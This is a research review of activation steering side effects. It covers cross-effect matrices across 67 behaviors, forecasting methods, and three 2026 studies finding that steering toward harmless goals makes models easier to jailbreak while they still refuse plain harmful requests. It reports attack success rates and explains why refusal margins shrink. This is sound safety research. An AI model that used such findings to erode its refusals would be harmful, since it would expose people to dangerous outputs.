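*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) steers models toward particular values and scores each method by its net steering effect, which is the target effect minus the spillover. The target effect is the probability that a steered response emphasizes the intended value more than the unsteered response does. Spillover is the average of this probability over the other values. A method that raises the emphasis on every value equally therefore scores zero.

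The net effect is the target effect minus the spillover, both of which are probabilities where 50% means no change. A method that barely works, with a target effect of 55% and a spillover of 50%, gets a net effect of 5 points, which avoids the problem with small denominators. However, a method that strongly suppresses the other values, with a spillover of 20%, scores higher than one that has the same target effect and leaves them alone. Under SteeringSafety's formula, that suppression would count as a side effect.

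For each measure of side effects, Yang and colleagues subtract the steered score from the unsteered one, so a positive number means damage. They then average eleven such measures with equal weight. In the worked example, a signed average gives a loss of 0.095, close to the average absolute change. But gains can cancel losses. If the score for common misconceptions had risen by 0.40 instead of 0.02, the signed average would be zero and entanglement would be 0.255, although sycophancy and moral judgment would be just as damaged. A signed average makes sense for operators who would accept worse sycophancy in exchange for better factual accuracy, but many would not.

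Yang and colleagues also measure most methods at many steering strengths and plot side effects against success on the target. SteeringSafety reports only the setting its search selected for each method, and these settings differ widely in how much they change the target. With a curve, readers can compare two methods at the strengths where they are equally successful on the target. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) also estimates how each behavior changes as steering gets stronger.

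To choose a single steering strength, Yang and colleagues use another score, taken from an earlier benchmark called AxBench. An LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the intended concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, and it is zero if any of them is zero. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A method can't score well by doing very little, because a reply that leaves out the concept scores zero even if it is perfectly fluent. But a change in sycophancy or moral judgment would affect the ratings only if it also made the reply less relevant or less fluent.

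### Changes within a single dataset

All of these formulas start from the average score on each dataset, and different changes in a model's answers can produce the same average. If steering corrects 50 answers on a test and makes 50 correct answers wrong, the score doesn't change and entanglement is zero. Siu and colleagues' averages over a whole perspective can also obscure shifts in its parts, as they acknowledge.

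The target score can also mislead, as it did for the fine-tuned models in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a paper presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. Steering mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in those models. In pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, it suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended.

A bias score can hide a drop in irrelevant answers. For example, suppose that out of 100 answers a model gives 50 that fit a stereotype, 30 that contradict it and 20 that are irrelevant. A common way to score bias is to take the stereotyped answers as a share of the relevant ones, which here is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. If steering turns 15 of the irrelevant answers into ones that contradict the stereotype, the score falls to 50 out of 95, or 52.6%. The score alone would suggest that steering had made the model less prone to stereotypes,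 even though it gives as many stereotyped answers as before.

The paper hypothesizes that fine-tuning makes a model's activation space more anisotropic, meaning activations vary much more along some directions than others. Unrelated behaviors might then share the same few directions, so steering one would disturb the rest.

SteeringSafety uses only fine-tuned chat models, the kind in which the unexpected result appeared. Its implicit bias test records whether the model chose the correct answer, which is a different measure from the one in the invented example. Still, a rise in accuracy alone can't show that the model relies less on stereotypes. Checking that would require counting stereotyped mistakes separately from other wrong answers, before and after steering.

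## What do 67 behaviors measured against each other show?

Siu and colleagues steer each model toward five targets and summarize the side effects of each experiment in a single entanglement score. With so few targets, it is hard to tell whether side effects follow any pattern. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong and colleagues steered three models toward 67 behaviors, one at a time, and measured all 67 each time.

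The results form a cross-effect matrix, a table whose rows are the steered behaviors and whose columns are the measured ones. For example, the entry in the empathy row and humor column is the change in humor when someone steers for empathy. The diagonal entries, where the row and column are the same behavior, show whether steering changed the behavior it targeted. All other entries measure side effects.

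The behaviors belong to seven groups: general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. Most are traits someone might want in an assistant, such as asking clarifying questions, using analogies, writing tests for code or calming an angry customer. The safety behaviors include refusing borderline requests and detecting harmful intent. Sycophancy, social bias and political leaning are not included, so the matrix mostly complements SteeringSafety.

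### Building the matrix

Ong and colleagues steered Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They computed each steering direction as a difference of means from about 50 pairs of contrastive prompts, and added it at one middle layer, which was the same for every behavior in a given model.

They first found the range of steering coefficients that kept the text coherent, meaning that steering raised perplexity by at most 20% and didn't make the text too repetitive. They then ran each steered model at five coefficients in that range, on 16 prompts from each of six prompt sets. They chose prompts that could elicit the behaviors. For example, one set contains harmless requests that look harmful, and another contains ambiguous requests.

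For each of the 67 steered behaviors, every model wrote four responses to each of 96 prompts at each of five coefficients, or about 128,600 responses per model. An LLM judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B, rated every response on all 67 behaviors, for a total of more than eight million ratings per model.

For 64 of the behaviors, the judge uses a scale from 1 to 4, with a description and an example for each level. The other three behaviors are yes-or-no questions. Ong and colleagues average the ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it, instead of using the most likely rating. If the judge gives 70% to a rating of 3 and 30% to a rating of 4, the score is 3.3. This captures small shifts that a whole-number rating would hide.

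Each prompt has 20 scores for each measured behavior, four at each of the five coefficients. Ong and colleagues fit a straight line through these scores, and its slope shows how fast the behavior changes as steering gets stronger. Each entry in the matrix is the average slope over the prompts. If the coefficients run from −0.02 to 0.02 and the average score rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4, the slope is 0.4/0.04 = 10, which corresponds to a change of 0.4 points over the full range. A straight line is a fair summary of most of the data. A test found curvature in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but curves fit only slightly better than straight lines.

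An average slope can differ from zero by chance, so each entry needs a significance test. On Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues tested 3,432 side effects. Even if steering had no side effects, a 5% threshold would flag about 170 of them. So they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and counts the k effects up to that rank as significant. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant effects to about 5%. In total, 1,124 effects passed, so the p-value cutoff was about 0.016.

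The tests include only rows where steering worked, meaning it moved the behavior's own score in the intended direction in at least one prompt set and never moved it significantly the wrong way. On both Gemma models, 52 of the 67 behaviors qualified, and on Qwen2.5-7B, 47 did.

### How common and how large the side effects are

Steering toward one ordinary trait usually changed between a third and a half of the others. Of the side effects tested, 33% were significant on Gemma-3-4B, 49% on Gemma-3-12B and 50% on Qwen2.5-7B.

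Most of the changes were small. The median significant effect, measured from one end of the coefficient range to the other, was 0.20 points on Gemma-3-4B and 0.25 on the other two models. Only 7% of significant effects on Gemma-3-4B exceeded half a point, compared with 22% or 23% on the others. But some side effects were as large as a change someone might steer for on purpose. The largest on Gemma-3-4B came from steering the model to explain its policies clearly when it declines a request, which raised initiative (offering suggestions the user didn't ask for) by 1.09 points.

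The side effects in the matrix probably come from the particular steering directions and not from disturbing the activations in general. When Ong and colleagues steered with a random direction at 7.5 times the normal coefficient, the scores moved by only about 0.007 points. This control is weak evidence on its own because it covered just six cases with one sample each. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) ran a much larger control on the target behavior, with 20 random directions for each of 109 steering settings. The real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random directions of the same length left it almost unchanged.

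The scores are less certain than the significance tests suggest, because they all depend on the judge. A second judge from another company, Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-27B, ordered the responses almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Agreement with a person was much weaker. One of the researchers rated 20 responses for each of 15 headline behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, but did so by correcting ratings drafted by a language model. Only four behaviors reached the team's preset pass mark of 0.70: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and use of analogies. The lowest correlation was 0.30.

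Initiative and example generation were not among the four, but one or the other is the measured behavior in six of the nine strongest side effects that Ong and colleagues list for Gemma-3-4B. One rater and 20 responses per behavior are too few to settle which ratings are right. Agreement between two language models doesn't settle it either, since both may misread responses in the same way. Ong and colleagues claim only that their results are consistent under these judges.

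### Elaboration against terseness

Many side effects in the matrix occur together. Steering for clear explanations of policy raises initiative, example generation and step-by-step teaching, and makes advertising copy less punchy. Steering for minimal answers lowers initiative and example generation by about 0.9 points each.

One way to measure this is to approximate the whole matrix M with two lists of numbers. Each steered behavior i gets a number aᵢ, each measured behavior j gets a number bⱼ, and the approximation is

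Mᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢ bⱼ

The best choice of the two lists is the matrix's top component, which accounts for about 64% of the variance on all three models. Its b values are positive for initiative, example generation and step-by-step teaching, and negative for punchiness and minimal answers. The component therefore runs from terse answers to elaborate ones, and each steering direction's a value measures how far it moves the model along that axis.

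The scores' common movement seems to come from steering, rather than from the judge favoring longer responses or from overlap among the behaviors. A steering direction's a value has a correlation of about 0.93 with how much the direction lengthens the text. But when Ong and colleagues subtracted the part of each score that length could predict, the top component explained even more of the variance, between 71% and 76%. If many of the 67 behaviors were the same thing under different names, their scores should also move together on ordinary text from the unsteered models, but there the largest component explained only about 10% of the variance.

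Prompts can produce a similar effect. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 style instructions common in chatbot research and found that asking a model to be concise made it seem significantly less expert. Trying to restore the lost trait with further prompting or activation steering often weakened the style originally requested.

The verbosity axis accounts for 64% of the side effects by size, but it doesn't account for most of them by number. For 43% to 50% of the significant side effects, the axis accounts for less than half of the effect, and 80% to 85% of them keep their sign when the axis is removed. For four core safety behaviors, the axis accounts for 41% of the squared effects on Gemma-3-4B and 43% on Gemma-3-12B, compared with 60% on Qwen2.5-7B. Correcting a steered Gemma model for verbosity would therefore leave most of its changes in safety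 behavior in place.

Ong and colleagues also estimated how many separate patterns the matrix contains. If σₖ is the strength of component k, the effective number of components is

(Σ σₖ²)² / Σ σₖ⁴

The effective number of components equals 1 if one component accounts for all the variation and n if n components contribute equally. With all columns put on the same scale so that sensitive behaviors didn't dominate, it was just under 5 on each model. Shuffling the matrix entries raised it to between 23 and 26, so the side effects are much more orderly than chance would produce. Only the first component, the elaboration axis, has a clear interpretation, because the later ones weren't stable enough to name.

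### When the two directions disagree

The matrix has separate entries for the side effect of steering behavior A on behavior B and that of steering B on A, and the two can differ. For example, the judge scores thoroughness by how completely a response covers the relevant aspects of a question, and uncertainty disclosure by how openly the model describes its confidence and the gaps in its knowledge. In a hypothetical case, steering for thoroughness might raise uncertainty disclosure by 0.3 points because a complete answer also covers what is unknown, while steering for uncertainty disclosure might lower thoroughness by 0.2 points because the model fills its answer with caveats.

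No symmetric measure of similarity can predict both effects. Such a measure gives the same value for A to B as for B to A, so any forecast based on it must be the same for both entries. If it forecasts a rise, it has the wrong sign for the effect on thoroughness, and if it forecasts a fall, it has the wrong sign for the effect on uncertainty disclosure. The forecast with the smallest squared error is the average of the two effects, 0.05, which is off by 0.25 points each time. Measuring similarity more accurately wouldn't help.

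Among the pairs of behaviors where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, depending on the model. There were 39 such pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 95 on Gemma-3-12B and 53 on Qwen2.5-7B. To check whether noise explained them, Ong and colleagues split the prompts into random halves 200 times and recomputed the effects. Between 95% and 100% of the opposite-signed pairs kept both signs in both halves.

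### How little cosine similarity explains

The symmetric measure researchers use most is the cosine similarity of two steering directions. It is the dot product of the directions after scaling both to length one, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It takes almost no compute, which makes it appealing as a safety check. If the direction for cheerfulness is nearly perpendicular to the direction for refusal, one might expect steering toward cheerfulness to leave refusal unchanged.

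Ong and colleagues fit a line that predicts each side effect from the cosine similarity of the two behaviors' steering directions, and tested it on behaviors they had left out of the fit. It explained 6% of the variance on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen2.5-7B. They then tried several corrections, including whitening, which adjusts for the tendency of all steering directions in a model to point broadly the same way. Whitening raised the figures for the Gemma models to 22% and 23% but did not help on Qwen. They picked the best variant for each model after seeing the results, so even 23% is a generous estimate.

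The corrections were also inconsistent across models. When Ong and colleagues removed the component that all the directions share, the explained variance fell from 19% to 3% on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 1% to 23% on Gemma-3-12B. A developer with a new model could not know in advance which version of the measure to trust.

Opposite-signed pairs are a minority, so they can't be the whole explanation, and cosine similarity also does badly on pairs whose effects agree. For example, Ong and colleagues compared how similar each steered behavior's direction was to the refusal direction with how much steering changed refusal. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 on the three models, none clearly different from zero. A filter that rejects steering directions for being too similar to refusal would need a clearly positive correlation to work.

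Raj reached a similar conclusion with a different setup. He steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward the seven behaviors that Panickssery and colleagues had used, and measured every behavior while steering each of the others. He repeated this at seven depths in each model, for a total of 1,176 measurements. He scored behaviors without an LLM judge, using the probability the model gave to an answer in a two-choice question. The rank correlation between cosine similarity and side effect was 0.29. To test whether this could be chance, he recomputed it for all 5,040 ways of reassigning the seven behavior names, and the p-value was the lowest that such a test can give. Cosine similarity therefore gives some information about the direction of a side effect but almost none about its size, since the correlation fell to 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs.

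Side effects in his experiments also depended heavily on the layer. They averaged about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the way through the model, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six depths. Cosine similarity does not capture this difference in how strongly layers respond to steering.

Overlap between two directions doesn't seem to cause the side effect. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that a steering direction made perpendicular to the direction for an untargeted behavior, which removes the overlap, could still bring out that behavior at rates of up to 80%.

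### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Filling in the matrix takes about 30 to 35 hours of GPU time per model for each prompt set, or around 200 hours for all six, so Ong and colleagues tried to forecast the entries without steering the model. They use between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary responses per model and record each response's activations at the layer where steering would add the direction and at a later one, which they call the readout layer. The judge scores the same responses on all 67 behaviors.

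They then train a probe for each behavior. A probe is a vector r whose dot product with an activation estimates the judge's score for that behavior. It only has to detect the behavior in the activations of ordinary text, whereas a steering direction has to produce it, so even the behaviors that steering couldn't change have probes.

The next step is to estimate how a push changes between the earlier layer and the readout layer. The layers in between are nonlinear, but Ong and colleagues approximate all of them with a single matrix W, chosen so that multiplying it by an activation at the earlier layer gives the best estimate of the activation at the readout layer. Both the probes and W come from ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is important because each activation contains thousands of numbers (3,584 on Qwen2.5-7B) and there are only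 one or two thousand responses to learn from.

If vᵢ is the direction for the steered behavior i, then W vᵢ is the estimated push at the readout layer. The forecast is its dot product with the probe for the measured behavior j:

M̂ᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

A positive result means that steering toward i should raise j, and a negative one means that it should lower j.

Thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure show how this can give opposite signs. Imagine again a model whose activations have only two numbers. The steering direction for thoroughness is (1, 0) and the one for uncertainty disclosure is (0, 1). The layers in between leave the first number alone and halve the second, so the pushes arrive as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Let the probe for thoroughness be (1, −1) and the probe for uncertainty disclosure (1, 1). The forecasts are:

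| Steered behavior | Effect on thoroughness | Effect on uncertainty disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1 | 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1 |
| Uncertainty disclosure | 0 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 | 0 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

Each steering direction raises the behavior it targets. Steering for thoroughness also raises uncertainty disclosure, while steering for uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness. The cosine similarity between the two steering directions is 0, which would suggest no side effects in either case. The forecast can differ between the two cases because it compares a steering direction with a probe, and each case uses a different direction and a different probe.

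Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, attempts a related forecast for features from sparse autoencoders, the kind of direction Anthropic steered with. He uses a feature's statistics, computed before steering, to predict how consistent its effect will be and how much it will disturb unrelated features inside the model. Ong and colleagues instead forecast changes in the text the model writes.

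### How good the forecasts are

Ong and colleagues tested the method on behaviors it had no measurements for. They hid one row of the matrix at a time, forecast it, and computed the rank correlation between the forecast and the measured side effects. They included only the measured behaviors whose probes were reliable on unsteered text, between 37 and 46 per model. These are the average rank correlations:

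| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine similarity, whitened | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the row of the most similar measured behavior | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Repeating the measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast, in the fourth row, did better than either version of cosine similarity on every model, but its correlation was a modest 0.35 to 0.39. Repeating the whole measurement with new prompts would give an estimated correlation of 0.83 to 0.91, so most of the order in the side effects is real and the forecast misses it. Copying the row of the most similar behavior also did better, but it requires measuring the rest of the matrix first.

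Hiding a column instead of a row tests whether the method can predict how a new behavior responds to all the steering directions. The correlations in this test were 0.27, 0.34 and 0.37, and whitened cosine similarity did about as well on the two Gemma models.

For a developer, the sign of a side effect may be more useful than its rank. Among the tenth of side effects it forecast to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity got 66% to 75% right on its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant on any of the three models. The method's clearer advantage is coverage, because cosine similarity needs a working steering direction for both behaviors, which excluded 19% to 28% of the cases the method flagged.

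The method is worse at finding large side effects than at judging their signs. The tenth of entries with the largest forecasts contained only about a fifth of the truly large effects. The size of a side effect depends more on which behavior is measured, which explains 34% to 49% of the variance, than on which is steered, which explains only 5% to 15%. Because some behaviors move whatever is steered, someone who already has a matrix for the model can find a new direction's largest side effects more reliably by listing the behaviors that usually move most than by using the forecast. Between 42% and 54% of the top five behaviors on such a list were among the most affected, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast.

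Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced the estimate W vᵢ with the actual change in activations, measured by running the steered model, the rank correlations were still only 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34. Retraining the probes on measured side effects raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.70. Probes trained only on ordinary text apparently work poorly on steered activations, probably because steering produces activations that ordinary text doesn't. Better probes might therefore improve the method, but training them on steered responses would remove its main advantage, which is that it doesn't need any.

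Forecasts for safety behaviors were weaker still. For the four core safety behaviors, the rank correlation was 0.18 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 on Qwen2.5-7B. Ranking the behaviors by how much they usually move did worse (0.04 and 0.10), but a ranking of four items is very noisy. On a wider set of ten safety behaviors, the forecast reached only 0.11 and 0.07, while the ranking by usual movement reached 0.13 and 0.18. Measuring ten behaviors after steering takes far less work than filling in a 67-by-67 matrix, so a developer concerned about safety has little reason to rely on a forecast for them.

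## Does steering toward a harmless goal weaken refusal of harmful requests?

In SteeringSafety, the experiments that target refusal weaken it on purpose. Three studies from 2026 instead steer models mostly toward ordinary goals, such as answering in a fixed format or no longer refusing innocent questions, and check whether they still refuse harmful requests, both asked plainly and inside a jailbreak. In each study, steering made some models much easier to jailbreak, often while they kept refusing the same requests when asked plainly.

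### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé tested their three requirements (general, control and robust specificity) on steering that reduces over-refusal and on steering that reduces unfaithful answers. In an unfaithful answer, the model ignores text in the prompt that contradicts what it learned in training. This is a form of what SteeringSafety calls intrinsic hallucination.

| | Steering against over-refusal | Steering against unfaithful answers |
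|---|---|---|
| Target | Answering harmless questions that look harmful | Following a text that contradicts the model's own knowledge |
| General specificity | MMLU, GSM8K and fluency | MMLU, GSM8K and fluency |
| Control specificity | Refusing plain harmful requests | Answering correctly when the prompt contains no text |
| Robust specificity | Refusing harmful requests inside a jailbreak | Answering correctly when the prompt contains a distracting text |

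The control test on over-refusal used 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that detects harmful content, scored the replies. The robustness test used 2,500 prompts, made by putting each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of each of those requests.

The tests for unfaithful answers work differently. One question asks who won the American college basketball championship in 1994, and the correct answer is Arkansas. If the prompt contains a text saying that Duke won in 1994, a faithful model should answer Duke. If the text instead says that Kentucky won in 1996, it is irrelevant, and the model should still answer Arkansas.

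Goyal and Daumé steered four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using five methods. One uses a difference of means, one uses the weights of a linear classifier, and two train a vector on example answers. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, computes a direction for over-refusal, removes its overlap with the direction for justified refusal, and erases the resulting direction from the activations. To give the other four methods a similar chance to preserve refusal, Goyal and Daumé added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples that define the wanted behavior.

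### Safe when asked plainly, weaker under attack

These are the average changes, in percentage points, over the 20 combinations of model and method:

| | Steering against over-refusal | Steering against unfaithful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Target behavior | +14 | +17 |
| General ability (MMLU) | −3 | −3 |
| Control test | −1 | −1 |
| Robustness test | −16 | −18 |

One of the two methods that train a vector on example answers caused about two thirds of the loss on MMLU. With the other methods, an evaluation that used only the control test would have shown almost no side effects from steering.

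The robustness score fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations for over-refusal. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop. With a difference-of-means vector, its safety score fell from 0.97 to 0.93 on plain harmful requests and from 0.55 to 0.27 on jailbroken ones. Its score of 0.55 before steering means the jailbreaks already often worked, so steering made an existing weakness worse.

Goyal and Daumé observe that the methods that reduced over-refusal the most were often the ones that weakened jailbreak resistance the most, but the relationship is loose. On a harder set of harmless questions, partial orthogonalization raised the share that Llama-3.1-8B answered by 57 points, to 100%, and lowered its jailbreak resistance by 25 points. One of the trained vectors, which was meant to raise that share, lowered it by 21 points in the same model and still reduced jailbreak resistance by 19 points.

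Adding examples of justified refusal didn't help much either. The four methods that could use these examples reduced over-refusal about as well without them, and lost about as much resistance to jailbreaks.

In the experiments on unfaithful answers, distracting texts did even more damage. When the prompt contained a distracting text, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 25% of the questions correctly before steering and between 1% and 8% after. This result doesn't concern refusal, and it may not be a separate side effect. The vectors seem to have made the models rely on whatever text was in the prompt, relevant or not, so the distracted answers may come from the same change that produced the faithful ones.

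### Why plain requests miss the damage

Part of the explanation is how Goyal and Daumé tuned the methods. For over-refusal, they chose the coefficient that maximized the share of harmless but harmful-looking questions the model answered minus the share of harmful requests it answered. This penalized settings that made the model comply with plain harmful requests, but not settings that weakened its resistance to jailbreaks.

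Jailbreaks work by making a harmful request resemble a harmless one, and this resemblance appears in the model's activations. Goyal and Daumé recorded activations in Qwen-2.5-7B at the last token of the prompt and plotted them along their two main directions of variation. Harmful requests with a jailbreak in front were much closer to the harmless requests than plain harmful ones were.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, give a simple formula for what follows. Suppose a model refuses when a score for harmfulness is above some threshold, and the score is the dot product of the activation h with a fixed vector w. Steering with vector v and coefficient α changes the score to

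w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

The added term doesn't depend on the prompt, so steering shifts the score of every request by the same amount. The following table uses invented numbers, with a threshold of 5 and steering that lowers every score by 2.

| Prompt | Score before | Score after | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 9 | 7 | Still refuses |
| Harmful request inside a jailbreak | 6 | 4 | Now answers |
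| Harmless question that looks harmful | 6 | 4 | Now answers |
| Ordinary question | 1 | −1 | Still answers |

Steering has reduced over-refusal as intended, and the plain harmful request still scores well above the refusal threshold. But the jailbroken request had the same score as the innocent question, so the same shift made the model answer both. A test on plain harmful requests can't detect that their margin above the threshold has shrunk until the shift is large enough to eliminate it. With a shift of −5, the model would answer the plain harmful request too.

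The picture simplifies real models, since it shows only two directions in the activations and refusal may not depend on a single score. It still fits the results of all three studies, including cases where models complied with plain harmful requests.

### Vectors computed from harmless data

Xiong and colleagues considered a developer who steers a model to make it more useful and an attacker who can only send it prompts. They used three older chat models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, and two steering vectors.

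The first vector was meant to make the models more compliant. The researchers took 100 harmless instructions, paired each with the start of a refusal and the start of a helpful reply, and found the main direction separating the two. The second vector, meant to make the models answer in JSON, a standard data format, is the average difference between the activations for prompts with and without an instruction to use JSON. The method sets each activation's component along this direction to the average for prompts with the instruction, much as ACE sets a component to a baseline.

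Both vectors worked as intended. The compliance vector cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1% on Gemma-7B, from 9% to 6% on Llama-2-7B and from 2% to 0% on Llama-3-8B. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON replies by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The researchers then sent the models 400 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. On Llama-3-8B, the compliance vector raised the attack success rate from 2% to 38.5% (an appendix gives 4% and 36%). In this case, the developer would have gotten the model to answer two more harmless prompts in a hundred, but it would also have answered more than a third of the harmful ones. The JSON vector raised the rate on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%.

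They also used three automated attacks, which rewrite a harmful request again and again in response to the model's replies. These are the attack success rates on Llama-2-7B:

| Attack | Requests tested | Unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 89% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

With 50 requests, the difference between 10% and 14% is two requests, so only the results for CoP are precise. However, all the changes go in the same direction.

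The compliance result is less surprising than the phrase "harmless data" suggests. The vector was built from harmless instructions, but it contrasts complying with refusing, so it is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. SteeringSafety uses a similar vector to remove refusal deliberately. The researchers' method for choosing the steering strength also worked against safety. They wanted a coefficient that kept ordinary answers good and refusals low, but they measured refusals on harmful questions. They also added the vector at nine layers, whereas Goyal and Daumé steered at one.

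JSON formatting is a better test of whether an unrelated goal can weaken refusal, and its effect was smaller. Xiong and colleagues checked it on a second set of harmful requests, SorryBench, using two judges. The JSON vector lowered refusal rates on the three models by 2 to 15 percentage points according to one judge and by 3 to 5 points according to the other. The refusal rates themselves differed widely between judges. The unsteered Llama-3-8B refused 25% of the requests according to one and 86% according to the other.

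Disturbing the activations in any direction may cause some of this damage. *The Rogue Scalpel* (ICLR 2026) reports that steering in a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Steering with harmless features from sparse autoencoders raised it by about as much. The 11.5% that the JSON vector produced on Llama-2-7B is within that range. The models and steering strengths differ, so the comparison is rough, but the JSON vector may have no special connection to refusal.

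The later version of *Steering Externalities*, accepted at ICML 2026, added truthfulness and reasoning to the list of harmless steering goals that weaken refusal. Truthfulness is close to extrinsic hallucination, one of SteeringSafety's targets.

### Nine behaviors on six models

The two studies above steered toward only a few goals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) used CAA vectors for nine behaviors: sycophancy, openness, hallucination, survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, accepting correction by humans, coordinating with other AI systems, awareness of being a text model, and opposition to LGBTQ rights. Few developers would want all of these, but none is defined in terms of refusal.

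The researchers steered Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 harmful requests in three forms: plain, inside a template that sets how the reply must begin, and inside a template that restricts its wording. Both templates are simple and fixed, unlike the automated attacks in the previous study. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies.

Steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the behavior and the model. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised it. The vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it, although that trait sounds more worrying. Reversing the sign of the vectors roughly reversed the effects, which random damage to the model would not do.

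Testing only plain requests can miss weakened refusal. Li and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B for instructions on counterfeiting money, once plainly and once in each of two templates. The unsteered model refused all three requests. After steering toward sycophancy, it still refused the plain request but complied with both templated ones.

The next table gives the average absolute change in attack success rate, in percentage points, across all nine behaviors and all steering strengths, so rises and falls do not cancel out.

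| Model | Plain requests | Template that dictates the opening | Template that restricts the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

All six models look stable on plain requests, and the largest is among the most stable, but the two largest changed the most under attack. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering. This holds only loosely within the Qwen family, where the 32-billion-parameter model changed less than the 14-billion-parameter one under one of the templates, and the other families include only one model each. The smaller Qwen models also already had higher attack success rates, so steering had less room to raise them.

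The paper's opening illustration is hard to reconcile with these averages. In it, steering toward self-awareness alone moves Qwen2.5-14B from 4% to 42% on harmful requests, but according to the text, the typical change without an attack is below 15 points. The 42% may be an exceptional case.

Steering also changed how often the models refused harmless questions. On the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector lowered both false refusals and resistance to attack, while the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made the models refuse far more harmless questions. In terms of the invented scores above, the first vector shifts every prompt down and the second shifts every prompt up. Measurements inside the models are consistent with this. On all but the smallest model, how far a vector pointed against the refusal direction predicted its effect on attack success very well, although cosine similarity predicted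 side effects poorly across the 67 behaviors.

Standard ability tests showed little sign of this. But Llama-2-7B lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU, so Li and colleagues' finding that general ability was virtually unchanged is too strong for that model. Their other test, on trivia, is uninformative for the Qwen models because each model's score is the same to the first decimal in every reported condition, which would be surprising if steering had been active during the test.

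### Do the prompts explain SteeringSafety's result?

The three studies seem to contradict SteeringSafety, where steering against hallucination or bias changed refusal by less than one percentage point. The difference may come from Siu and colleagues' test, which was unlikely to reveal a smaller refusal margin. They used GPT-4o to select only unmistakably harmful requests. The unsteered models complied with fewer than 5% of them, and the test included no jailbreaks.

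The best evidence that the choice of prompts matters comes from comparisons that changed only the prompts. Goyal and Daumé's steered models lost an average of 1 point on plain requests and 16 on jailbroken ones. In the audit of CAA vectors, the average change on Qwen2.5-14B was 3.3 points on plain requests and 15.6 or 20.6 under attack. If SteeringSafety had included jailbreaks, it might well have measured larger effects with the same vectors.

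But prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Xiong and colleagues saw large effects on plain requests. Their compliance vector pushed directly against refusal at nine layers, whereas SteeringSafety's hallucination and bias vectors targeted other behaviors and had to pass the KL filter. Many of these vectors barely improved the behaviors they targeted, so they might also have little effect on refusal, even under attack.

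SteeringSafety's filter offers limited protection because it checks the first token only on harmless prompts. Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models throughout a reply and found the largest differences in the first few tokens, where a model usually begins to refuse or help. The differences were larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, so a vector could pass the filter and still disturb the start of a refusal.

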